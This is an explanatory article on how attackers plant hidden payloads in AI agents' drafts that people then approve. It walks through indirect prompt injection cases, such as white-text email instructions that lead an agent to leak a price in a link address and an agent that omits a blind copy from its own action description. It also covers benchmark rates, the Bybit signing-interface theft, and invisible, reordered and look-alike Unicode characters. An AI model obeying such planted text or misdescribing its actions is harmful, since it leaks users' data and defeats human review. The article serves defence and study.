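# Hidden payloads in drafts that AI agents prepare and people approve

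## How an agent's draft becomes a person's action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It can search an inbox, open files, fetch web pages or run commands, so unlike a chatbot that only answers in text, it can change things outside the conversation. Because some of those changes are hard to undo, many products have the agent prepare an action and leave the last step to a person. For example, the agent drafts an email, and a person reads it and presses send.

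An output that waits for approval in this way is a draft, whether it is a message, a document, a spreadsheet or a code change. The commit is the person's act of sending, publishing, merging or accepting the draft, which makes it take effect. (In the version-control tool Git, a commit is a saved snapshot of files and does not by itself approve anything.) The point in the workflow where the draft waits is the commit gate. Designers put the gate there mainly to catch the agent's mistakes, but it also has to guard against attackers, who can get their own content into the draft by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Attacker content that the approving person does not notice, or sees but does not understand, is a hidden payload, which the commit delivers.

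Email is the most familiar case. A sales manager asks an agent to answer a customer who wants to know when an order will arrive. The agent finds the order, writes the reply, fills in the address and saves the message in the manager's drafts. The manager then presses send, which is the commit, and the customer receives a message from the manager with no sign that an agent wrote it.

Programmers propose changes to a program's code through pull requests. A developer describes a fault, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request on a site such as GitHub, where teams store and review code. A reviewer then looks at a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. If the change seems right, the reviewer merges the request, which makes the change part of the program.

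In a spreadsheet, approving an agent's draft can take only a click on an "accept" button. For example, an accountant might ask an agent to enter last month's invoices in a budget workbook. The agent proposes new rows and formulas, and the accountant accepts them. Other people may open the workbook for years afterwards.

In each of these cases, the agent worked from material that somebody else wrote: the customer's email, the fault report, a supplier's invoice. An attacker who can write any of that material can try to use it to plant a hidden payload in the agent's draft.

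### How a sentence in an email can steer an agent

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Cisco gives the example of a translation app that sends the model a fixed request to translate the following text from English into French, followed by whatever the user typed. The model translates a question about the library, but if the user types an order to forget the translation and print some other sentence, the model may well print that sentence. The developer meant the request as an instruction and the user's text as data, but the model gets both as one piece of text.

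There the attacker is the app's own user, which limits the harm. With an agent, the attacker can be anyone whose text the agent comes across. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked for that too. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

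Databases once had much the same weakness, in that text a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Engineers fixed this with the prepared statement, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the text can never become a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and security firms, makes this comparison and explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models. A language model processes trusted and untrusted text together, as a single stream of word fragments called tokens. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them.

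A developer also can't tell the agent to ignore every instruction it finds, because much of its usefulness comes from following such instructions, for instance the set-up notes that come with software. The agent has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement. The researchers conjecture that a persistent attacker will always get past defences inside the model. They have not proved this, and recent models are much harder to attack, but they advise treating the model as untrusted and enforcing the rules outside it.

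In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants.

### One attack from beginning to end

In a hypothetical case, Ruth buys parts for a small manufacturer and has an agent that reads her mail and drafts the replies. An attacker posing as a new supplier emails her a short, reasonable question about delivery terms. Below the signature, the attacker adds a passage in white text on a white background, instructing any assistant that drafts a reply to look up what the firm pays its current supplier and include the figure in the address of a link. Ruth sees only blank space there, but the agent reads the text regardless of its colour.

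Ruth asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. The agent reads the supplier's question and the white passage, treats both as part of the job, searches her mailbox for the price and writes a reply. The reply is polite and correct on the delivery terms. It ends with a link to the firm's general conditions, and the link's address, hidden behind the link text, contains the price.

She checks the draft and sees that it answers the question, has the right tone, and is addressed to the person who wrote to her. She presses send, and the attacker reads the price from the link. The attacker in this case is the recipient, but an attacker can also get the data from a message sent to someone else. If the draft contains an image that loads from the attacker's server, the data can go to that server when a mail program displays the message.

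Three things had to go wrong for this to work, and the attacker's chance is their product:

P(delivery) = P(agent follows the instruction) × P(payload gets into the draft, given that the agent follows) × P(person commits, given that the payload is in the draft)

As a hypothetical example, if the agent follows the instruction one time in ten, half of those attempts leave a working payload in the draft, and the person approves eight in ten of those drafts, then the attack succeeds 4% of the time, or about forty times in a thousand emails. Lowering any of these rates helps, and getting one close to zero would nearly be enough by itself. But we can't infer from a low rate for the agent how often the person will approve a bad draft, and a careful person doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

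### What the attacker gains from the person's commit

The approval gate hinders the attacker, but a payload that passes it is more useful to the attacker than one the agent could have sent alone.

When Ruth approves a message that an agent drafted, it goes out from her account. A customer who would be suspicious of a stranger therefore reads it as hers, and a colleague may open an attachment because they have worked with her for years. Ruth also has permissions that the agent may lack. For example, a firm can let an agent propose code but allow only senior developers to merge it. An attacker then needs a senior developer to merge the code, and can use the agent's draft to get one to do so. Afterwards, the records show an ordinary action by an authorised employee.

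Rules also limit what an agent may do unattended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for a person's approval before it runs many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which discusses a gap in that protection. Such a rule stops the agent from acting alone but allows the same action once a person approves it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of data thefts by prompt injection, says an agent is exposed when it combines access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a means of sending data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The only reliable remedy he knows is to remove one of the three, and the means of sending is usually the easiest to remove. When an agent can only write drafts, the person who sends them supplies that means. Ruth's agent had access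 to her mailbox and the attacker's email but could not send anything itself, so she completed the combination every time she pressed send. Security engineers do not assume that a person who approves a draft has approved everything inside it. The position paper counts people among the weaknesses that a design must allow for, since a user may agree to a prompt without understanding it.

Attackers want broadly three things from a draft. Ruth's attacker wanted exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. The draft doesn't have to mislead anyone about its subject for this to work, and all of its visible text can be true.

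An attacker may also aim to deceive the recipient. The agent's reply to a customer might give the attacker's bank account instead of the firm's, or link to a false login page. The payload is visible, but the approving person misses it because one account number looks much like another. The harm falls on the customer, who is less likely than Ruth to notice that anything is wrong and has less reason to check, because they trust the name on the message.

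The third aim is to plant code. A pull request can repair the fault it describes and also weaken a security check or add an attacker-controlled dependency (a software package that the program downloads and relies on). A formula in a workbook can do something similar on a smaller scale. Planted code keeps running after the commit, on the machines of people who never saw the draft, and it may later steal data, so the aims partly overlap.

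### How common drafting agents are, and how often injection works

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). There were 110 million such pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. Amplifying's public tracker, *Agent Trends*, gives a lower share, 21% of the pull requests it sampled up to the end of October, but it counts only public requests that carry an agent's visible mark.

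A single person oversees close to nine in ten agent pull requests, counting those that the reviewer leaves unchanged, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Group review is rare in projects of every size. The median project had one or two agent pull requests in three months, but projects with up to five contributors averaged about fifty because a few of them use agents very heavily. Email and spreadsheets leave no public record of this kind, so the number of such drafts that people approve is unknown.

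Published rates for the first factor in the product run from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, how long the attacker may keep trying and, probably, who built the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts worked. Some succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

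Those models are no longer current. Gray Swan, the security-testing firm behind the competition, has since built a benchmark from attacks used in such contests, and Anthropic published results on it in September 2026. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Against most models from other developers in the comparison, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time.

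However, Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of old attacks makes a model look more resistant than it is. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of attempts succeeded, which fell to 13% when Anthropic switched on the probes that check incoming material for injected instructions. Without the probes, all the successful attacks were on an older model, to which a safety filter had passed the request. This reflects well on Fable 5.1, but its users would still be exposed because the product passes requests to the same older model. The test did favour the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios, something a real attacker could seldom do.

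Office work is closer to Ruth's situation, and the best figures for it come from a security vendor, PromptArmor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark plants attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, 50.0% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming numbers and Anthropic in reassuring ones, but they also used different attacks, and PromptArmor modelled its own on recent real ones. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports an average success rate across many old and new models of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4% when fixed checks are used.

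These rates all describe the agent alone and don't account for a person who might stop the draft afterwards. Even at the lowest rate, that person's review is still needed. In June 2026, after about 6,000 attempts to inject one AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) agreed that developers' training against such attacks seemed to be working, but still advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. A cleverer attacker might still get through, and a sent email is hard to take back.

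## What an approval covers and what it misses

A hidden payload meets three conditions. The content has to be in the draft, so that the person's commit delivers it. It has to serve an attacker, meaning someone who arranged for it to be there and gains when it takes effect. And the person has to approve it without noticing it or without understanding what it does. If a buyer sees a strange account number, suspects fraud and pays anyway, the payload wasn't hidden, because she knew what she was approving.

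A payload can get past a reviewer in three ways. The screen may not show it, as with the address behind the link in Ruth's email. The reviewer may overlook it, which easily happens with a few changed digits in an account number. Or the reviewer may notice it but not understand it, as when an accountant sees a long formula in a new row and takes it for part of the arithmetic. A fuller display helps only with content that the screen left out. It can make overlooked content harder to find by adding more to read, and it doesn't help an accountant who has read the formula and misjudged it.

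A reviewer often can't tell from a draft whether an error is an attack or the agent's own mistake, because both can produce the same words. If the agent gets a supplier's account number wrong by mistake, the payment goes astray, but nobody planned it and probably nobody gains. An attacker, unlike an agent making a mistake, can choose to put the error where a reviewer is least likely to look. A firm that judges its reviewers by how many of the agent's mistakes they catch will therefore probably overestimate how many attacks they would catch.

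In ordinary phishing, the attacker has to persuade the victim with a message, and the victim can ask who sent it and why. A hidden payload reaches the reviewer inside work they requested from their own agent, so they have less reason to ask.

Some harm happens before anyone approves the draft. An agent steered by an attacker can leak data during its research, for instance by opening a web address that contains the data. Displaying a document can also leak information. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, noticed that a Word file could let a remote website record each time someone read it. Rejecting the draft doesn't undo this harm, so it falls outside the definition, and a commit gate can't prevent it.

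### Five premises behind a safe approval

Many developers rely on approval. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems used some form of it. The argument that a person's approval makes a draft safe runs roughly as follows:

1. The display shows everything in the draft that could do harm.
2. What the display showed is what takes effect.
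3. The reviewer looks at it.
4. The reviewer can tell harmful content from harmless content.
5. The information the reviewer relies on does not come from the attacker.
6. Therefore, a draft that the reviewer has approved is safe.

If the reviewer wants to avoid harm, the conclusion follows from the five premises. All five hold much of the time, but an attacker needs only one to fail and can choose which one to target.

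It is easiest to argue that the display shows everything when the draft is short and plain. A text message to one recipient has few places to hide anything, and a diff shows every changed line. Software can also make hidden characters visible. Kodathala and colleagues examined the code of the agent program OpenClaw and found that it does this on the card that asks a user to approve a command.

The researchers got a different result from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. One feature lets a tool question the user through a form, which passes on whatever text the tool supplies. The researchers set up two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. Both produced the same request, so a reviewer looking at the form could not have known which payment it was for. Each payment went through when the user accepted. Developers can avoid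 this problem because the standard directs sensitive requests to a separate mode.

### What you see is what you sign

Even a complete display of the draft is useless if the system then carries out something different. A system can guard against this by storing the draft at the moment of approval and carrying out only the stored copy. European payment rules already require something close to this for remote payments. The code that authorises a payment works only for the amount and payee that the payer saw. Some toolkits for building agents have a similar check. OpenAI's, for example, stops if the details of the action differ from those the user approved. Of the eight approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this, three blocked changes after approval, one blocked them partly, and four allowed them.

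Freezing the file still leaves a gap, which researchers on digital signatures described more than twenty years ago. A digital signature is a number computed from a file and the signer's secret key, and it lets anyone check that the file has not changed since. "What you see is what you sign" is the name for the requirement that signers see exactly what their signature covers. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees the bits of a file. A signer sees one representation of them, and the person who later verifies the signature sees another. They propose this requirement instead:

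F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

F_S stands for all the steps that turn the document into what the signer sees, F_V stands for the steps that turn it into what the verifier sees, and ≡ means that the two displays have the same meaning. The requirement must hold for every verifier, on any computer, at any time after the signing. The two displays don't have to look the same. For example, a faxed order is still valid when the print quality is worse at the other end.

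Kain and colleagues describe how an approval can fail. An employee sends an expense form to a manager, who approves it and passes it to the person who issues the cheques. The form displays modest sums on the manager's screen and large ones on the cheque issuer's. The file hasn't changed, so the manager's signature remains valid. The researchers found that common document and email formats of the time allowed this, because what a file displayed could depend on the date, the reader's computer or the contents of a remote file. A student could hand in an assignment before the deadline and keep improving the remote text that it displayed. Austria had addressed the problem by law, allowing signatures only on formats that exclude "dynamic changes" and "invisibilities". Few offices would accept that restriction on their email today. If an agent's draft contains a remote image, it can look different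 to the recipient from how it looked to the sender.

People sometimes sign a document without seeing any of it, which engineers call blind signing. Estonians have made hundreds of millions of signatures with their national ID cards, according to the thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*. When they signed through a web browser, the service supplied only a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, and the signer had to trust that the hash belonged to the right document.

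### Attention, judgement and outside information

Reviewers have good reason to look at what they approve, since it goes out in their name and they answer for the result, and a short email takes only seconds to read. But an agent can produce requests faster than anyone can read them. In the five toolkits with a built-in pause for approval, Kodathala and colleagues got a single step of the model to raise twenty requests at once, and none of the seven toolkits they could test limited the number. Habit also makes reviewers less attentive. In 2002, American universities had to prepare grant proposals in official spreadsheets that contained macros, small programs that run inside a document. Kain and colleagues expected the staff who handled them to always click "accept macros".

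The best argument for relying on a reviewer's judgement is that people know things no filter does, such as what price they agreed with a supplier last week and what they asked the agent to do. This knowledge helps less when the evidence of a problem is outside what the reviewer is shown. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, because the harmful step came earlier. Opening the file would probably reveal the problem here, but a file that has been edited several times may not show where its contents came from.

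In a test with 80 volunteers, people approved 55% of an agent's unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. That fell to 32.5% when they had all the relevant facts: the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps. Half of all the requests were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see at work, so the rates may not carry over to real workplaces.

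A careful and competent reviewer may also rely on information from the attacker. Ruth can avoid this by checking an account number against an old invoice, or by phoning the supplier on a number she already had. In practice, though, the handiest source is often the agent's own description of what it is about to do. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models the job of approving an email. The user had asked the agent to send a report to their boss, but the agent, under an attacker's control, added a blind copy to another address and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw that description, and all 15 refused when they saw a card that separate software had generated from the email itself (a form of trusted rendering). The experiment didn't measure how attentive people are, but a person who had only the agent's description could not have noticed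 the blind copy.

An accurate display doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reviewer also needs something reliable to compare it with. If Ruth checks a new account number against the supplier's latest email, and the attacker wrote that email, the numbers will match.

### The Bybit theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record went through after three human approvals, and no AI agent had prepared the transaction. On 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit was moving ether, a digital currency, from a cold wallet, kept offline for safety, to a hot wallet for everyday use. Bybit (2025) announced the same day that an attack had "masked the signing interface" during this routine transfer. More than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion, had gone to an unknown address.

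Three executives had to sign the transfer, which they did on a web page belonging to the wallet software Safe. The Lazarus Group, hackers who work for the North Korean state, had broken into a Safe developer's computer. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, Safe's team called the result "a disguised malicious transaction". After a forensic review, Bybit (2025) reported finding no sign of a break-in on its own systems.

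Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out the method from the web page's altered code. The page behaved normally until one of Bybit's signers was about to sign. It then kept a copy of the transfer on the screen and sent a different operation to the signer's hardware wallet, the small device that holds the signing key. Once the device had signed, the code put the original transfer back and attached the new signature to it, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. When the attackers had three signatures, they submitted the other operation themselves. That operation replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet with one of their own, and they emptied the wallet.

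Rivas and colleagues could only infer what the signers saw on the page, because Safe's server no longer provides the records. Their inference matches the account that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, gave in a livestream two hours after the theft, as reported in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Zhou said the page had shown the correct address and data, and that he had not checked the data on his hardware wallet before signing. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* also says the signers approved without verifying the details on the device.

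Checking the device could have prevented the theft but would not have been easy. The device received the true operation, mostly as long strings of digits and letters. The clearest warning was a field that changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of that type in January. The attackers had also named their function "transfer". Zhou was at home finishing work when he signed, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, and he learned of the theft half an hour later.

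Requiring three signatures added little protection, because all three signers relied on the same web page. According to CertiK, attackers had already taken about $50 million from the firm Radiant Capital in much the same way in October 2024.

Most prompt injections give an attacker less power than Lazarus got by breaking into Safe, because someone who plants text in an email usually can't control the program that displays the draft. But if an agent writes its own approval request, an attacker who steers the agent gains much of that power.

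### Two hard cases

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to compare suppliers, and the agent copies a claim from one supplier's website that its parts have passed a safety test. The supplier made this up. The website contains no instructions for the agent, which acted in good faith and did what Ruth asked. Ruth reads the claim, believes it and sends the comparison to her director. The claim is still a hidden payload, because the supplier planted it to mislead buyers and Ruth doesn't know it is false.

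This definition counts every dishonest advertisement that ends up in a report as a hidden payload, which may seem too broad. A narrower definition that required an instruction to the agent would be worse, because an attacker could do the same harm with a plain lie and fall outside it. If the supplier had honestly misread its own test results, the same sentence would be only a mistake. A filter that looks for injected instructions would find nothing in either case, and Ruth would have to ask the testing body.

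In the other case, the reviewer saw a link's text but did not hover over it to see the address. It seems best to count the address as not shown. If content counted as shown whenever a reviewer could call it up, almost nothing in an email would be hidden, since most mail programs can display a message's full source. The reviewer may still deserve some blame for not checking.

If the reviewer hovers over the link, the same address can become a different kind of payload, one that is visible but unnoticed or misunderstood. The reviewer may glance at the address and miss the unfamiliar domain, or read all of it and mistake the stolen price, a string of digits at the end, for a tracking number.

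## Invisible, reordered and look-alike characters

When Ruth hovers over a link and reads its address letter by letter, she relies on her screen showing the same letters that are in the draft. It usually does, but computers store text as numbers that stand for characters, and some of those characters are invisible, some change the order in which their neighbours appear, and some look the same as another letter.

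Nearly all current software uses Unicode, a standard for the world's writing systems that gives each character a number, called a code point. Programmers write a code point as U+ followed by the number in hexadecimal, which uses the letters A to F as extra digits. The capital letter A is U+0041. Version 18.0, from September 2026, has 172,848 characters, according to Constable (2026) in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback*.

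To display text, a program decodes the stored bytes into code points, applies any control characters and draws the rest in the chosen font. The reviewer sees only the drawn text. A language model works from the code points, and so does a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run.

### Why some characters draw nothing

Some writing systems need invisible characters to control layout. Most Persian letters join up, for example, and the zero width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two adjacent letters apart. Leroy and Davis (2024) point out in *Unicode Source Code Handling* that the Persian word for "update" contains this character, and that without it the same letters spell the name Behrooz. The zero width joiner (U+200D) makes adjacent characters join, and the zero width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may break.

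Variation selectors are also invisible. Each one specifies a particular version of the character before it, such as a mathematical sign with a slanted bar or the coloured form of an emoji. If the character has no such version, the selector usually changes nothing on the screen. There are 256 variation selectors, enough to represent every value of a byte, so a long enough sequence of them can encode any file.

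Software can't strip all of these characters from a draft without spoiling somebody's text, because people need them. They are also hard to count. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that, of 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters, 130 left no visible trace when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. The count leaves out variation selectors, which belong to another class. The researchers also warn that a character can be invisible in one program and appear as a symbol or a gap in another.

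### The letters inside the Welsh flag

The range that attackers abuse most, according to Microsoft, is the Tags block, which runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It contains an invisible copy of ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation marks. The tag for the letter A (U+0041) is U+E0041, for instance. Unicode introduced the tags so that software could mark the language of a passage, a use it has since deprecated. They survive in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which have no code points of their own. The Welsh flag consists of seven characters:

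| Code point | Character |
|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | black flag |
| U+E0067 | tag for g |
| U+E0062 | tag for b |
| U+E0077 | tag for w |
| U+E006C | tag for l |
| U+E0073 | tag for s |
| U+E007F | end of the sequence |

The tags spell "gbwls", for Great Britain and Wales. A phone that supports the sequence draws a single Welsh flag in place of all seven characters. Software that doesn't support it will normally draw a plain black flag, because the tags have no shape and don't affect the characters around them. In both cases, the person looking at the message sees no letters, but any program that receives the text gets all five. Invisible tags can also spell out a whole sentence, with or without a flag in front of it.

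### Hidden text going in and hidden text coming out

Embrace The Red's security blog post *ASCII Smuggler Tool* describes how Riley Goodside pasted ordinary-looking text into ChatGPT and the model produced a picture, because the text also contained a request for one in invisible tag characters. The post suggests that models can read tags because their training data contained some. Other invisible characters are usually less convenient for an attacker, who may have to get the model to decode them first. But Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that any two different invisible characters can encode any message, though the result is very long, and predicts that models will get better at reading such codes. A filter that looks only for tags will therefore miss some hidden text.

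Hidden text in a model's input is a kind of prompt injection, like the white passage in the email Ruth received. It doesn't have to reappear in the draft. If it causes the agent to write the wrong account number, that number will be in ordinary digits, and a search of the draft for invisible characters will find nothing. The search would have to cover the supplier's email before the agent read it.

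Text can also be hidden in what the model writes. The blog Embrace The Red demonstrated this with a chatbot that printed a short, harmless-looking line containing a message in tag characters. Copying the line into a decoder revealed the message. An agent under an attacker's control could hide a customer list in a polite reply in the same way, or in the address of a link, and the recipient could decode it. The blog points out that an attacker can exploit human review this way, because people forward and approve text without knowing what else is in it.

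The hidden part of a reply could also be a prompt injection aimed at the recipient's own assistant. Embrace The Red recommends that developers filter out tag characters both when text enters the model and when it leaves. Reviewers can't see these characters, so they can help only if the display marks them, as OpenClaw's approval card does.

### When code runs in a different order from the one displayed

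Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right. Unicode's rules for arranging such mixed text sometimes give the wrong result, so Unicode also has invisible bidirectional control characters that change the order in which neighbouring text appears. If an author puts a right-to-left override in front of the letters a, b and c, the screen displays c, b, a, although the stored order is unchanged. Other controls make a group of characters move as one block. By nesting these blocks, an author can display a line in almost any order.

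Attackers had long used this to disguise the names of files in emails. In November 2021, Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, applied it to source code. Compilers reject stray control characters in most places, but they allow them in comments (notes for human readers, which the compiler skips) and in strings (pieces of text that the program uses as data). A control character inside a comment can still affect how the rest of the line looks. The researchers realised that they could rearrange a line so that the displayed version was also valid code, with a different meaning. One of their examples, put into plain words, looks like this:

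Displayed: [comment: begin admins only] if the user is an administrator, then

Stored: [comment: if the user is an administrator, then begin admins only]

The reviewer sees a short comment followed by a security check. In the stored order, the check is inside the comment, so the compiler skips the check and everyone gets administrator rights.

The reverse trick makes a live instruction look like part of a comment. One of the researchers' programs appears to withdraw 50 from a bank account that holds 100. The apparent last word of a comment is actually an instruction to stop, so the program never makes the withdrawal. A third version extends a string so that two pieces of text that look identical no longer match. Boucher and Anderson wrote test programs in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and JavaScript. Each program looked as though it would print nothing, but it printed "You are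 an admin."

Storing the draft at the moment of approval doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer and the compiler read the same unchanged file as different programs. The signature researchers' requirement that two displays have the same meaning doesn't cover this case either, since a compiler has no display. The reviewer would need a rendering that shows the file as the compiler reads it.

Many editors show comments in a separate colour, and in some of them the colours near the control characters were odd. The cursor could also jump as it moved along the line. Boucher and Anderson doubt that most developers would notice these clues, and an attacker could test several versions in the reviewer's editor beforehand. The editor Vim already showed the control characters as numbers on two of the three operating systems tested, but Visual Studio Code and the websites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket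 displayed the deceptive version.

Agents ask people to approve commands as well as code. The paper *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (November 2026) warns that, for the same reason, someone responding to a request for administrator rights can approve a different command from the one on the screen.

Leroy and Davis describe a related trick that needs no reordering. Unicode has several characters that end a line, and some programming languages recognise only a few of them. If a text editor starts a new line at a character that the compiler doesn't recognise as a line ending, the reviewer sees a comment and, on the line below, a safety check. The compiler treats both as one line, so the check becomes part of the comment.

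### Two names that look identical

A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code point. The Latin H and the Cyrillic letter for the sound "n" are homoglyphs that look identical in most fonts. Boucher and Anderson wrote a program with two functions (named pieces of code that other code can call) whose names both looked like sayHello. The function spelled with the Latin H printed a greeting, and the one spelled with the Cyrillic letter printed "Goodbye, World!" A line that seemed to call the first function called the second.

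The attack worked in ten of the twelve languages the researchers tested, although the GCC compilers rejected the C and C++ versions and Rust's compiler printed a warning. The researchers suggest that a serious attacker could make a false copy of the function that protects passwords. The copy would do the real function's work correctly, so tests of the result would still pass, but it would also send each password to the attacker.

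The false name can be as short as one letter. Leroy and Davis give a program that seems to set every number in a table to zero. It uses the letter i to count the rows and an identical-looking Cyrillic letter to count the columns, so it clears only the diagonal. Their example is harmless, and they note that a programmer who switches between keyboards can make the same kind of error by accident.

Look-alike characters were a problem in web addresses even before Unicode domain names were a concern. In July 2000, fraudsters registered a copy of paypal.com with a capital I in place of the final l. Unicode added many more look-alike pairs. In *Source Code Handling*, Davis (2023) gives a version of the same address with a Cyrillic а as its second letter. If an agent's draft linked to that version, Ruth would miss the substitution even if she read the whole address.

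The software project curl makes a program that transfers data over the internet. Its *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes how a contributor, James Fuller, tricked the project's reviewers to teach them about look-alike characters. He proposed a large clean-up of some scripts and replaced one letter in a web address with a look-alike. No human reviewer or automatic check caught the change, and Fuller told the project about it afterwards in a presentation. This was a single trial, so it doesn't give a catch rate, but the reviewers were experienced and couldn't see the difference by reading the address.

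In a reconstruction that replaced a Latin g with an Armenian letter, GitHub's diff marked the line as changed but displayed the same address before and after. A reviewer might well mistake that for a spacing change. Gitea, another code-hosting site, displayed a warning in a similar case.

### Warnings, compiler errors and the argument about a ban

Boucher and Anderson notified nineteen organisations and published 99 days later. Nine eventually committed to a fix. Rust's compiler now stops with an error when it finds a bidirectional control character in the source, and GCC prints a warning by default. LLVM's developers put their check in a separate tool to avoid slowing down their compiler. The Java team said code editors should deal with the problem.

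Code-hosting sites could act without waiting for the compilers. In October 2021, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* announced the site's first banner, which appears on files that contain such text. GitLab and Visual Studio Code began to mark likely homoglyphs too. In May 2025, GitHub added a warning for hidden text, which can make code look one way and "be interpreted another way, especially by AI" (GitHub, 2025). It pointed to the Rules File Backdoor, an attack through the instruction files of coding assistants. The new warning would not have helped curl later that month, because a homoglyph isn't hidden. On the day curl complained, GitHub told the project that it was working on a fix.

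Boucher and Anderson's simplest remedy is for programming languages to ban bidirectional control characters. They prefer a narrower rule that would ban only those whose effect is still active when the comment or string ends. GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for the researchers and found 7,444 that broke the narrower rule, but 98.8% were false alarms. Most of the false alarms probably came from tools that insert the characters carelessly, so the number should fall as toolmakers fix this. The other commits included deliberately obscured JavaScript, a security tool's test example, and public tests of the attack by two organisations that had received advance notice of it.

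Leroy and Davis, writing for Unicode, argue against banning these control characters. People who program in Hebrew or Arabic need them to keep their code readable, and a ban would miss some deceptive code that doesn't contain them. In one example, a loop appears to run from the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet to the last. The range in the code actually goes from last to first, so the loop never runs, but the display reverses the two ends. Leroy and Davis recommend that code editors keep each name, comment and string in its proper place on the line, and let only the text inside it run from right to left. For displays that can't do this, such as a diff in an email, they describe a tool that inserts the necessary control characters.

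Their remedy is better for the people who write these languages, but it depends on whoever makes the reviewer's display. A firm that writes all its code in English can adopt a ban immediately and lose almost nothing. curl went further and, after rewriting many of its own test files, now refuses every character outside ASCII except for a short list. A Greek or Russian firm couldn't do that. Leroy and Davis also advise against highlighting every letter that resembles an English one, because Greek or Russian text would trigger constant false alarms and people would switch the warning off.

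### How software can compare look-alikes

Unicode's method for finding homoglyphs is in its Technical Standard 39, which covers security. The method converts each piece of text into a "skeleton", in which all characters that look alike have the same representative. For two different pieces of text X and Y, the test is:

X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

The real paypal.com and the version with the Cyrillic letter have the same skeleton. A single character can also have the same skeleton as a sequence, as m does with r followed by n. The skeleton is only for comparison, and software shouldn't display it or replace the original text with it.

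The test needs two names to compare. If a draft contains only the false address, a program has to get the real one from somewhere else, perhaps the company's earlier correspondence. In code, the genuine function may be in another file, which the reviewer's diff won't include. Rust's compiler deals with this by comparing all the names in a package. Leroy and Davis think a compiler could do better by comparing each name with every name in use at that point, including those from other people's libraries.

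A program can also look for words that mix alphabets, which doesn't require a second name for comparison. This would catch the false sayHello. It would miss a name written entirely in Cyrillic letters that imitates an English one, and it would flag some legitimate names, since a Russian programmer may have good reason to join the Latin abbreviation HTTP to a Russian word. Under the rule in Technical Standard 55, which Leroy and Davis edited, a program therefore splits names into parts and flags a part only if it mixes alphabets and could pass for a word in a single one.

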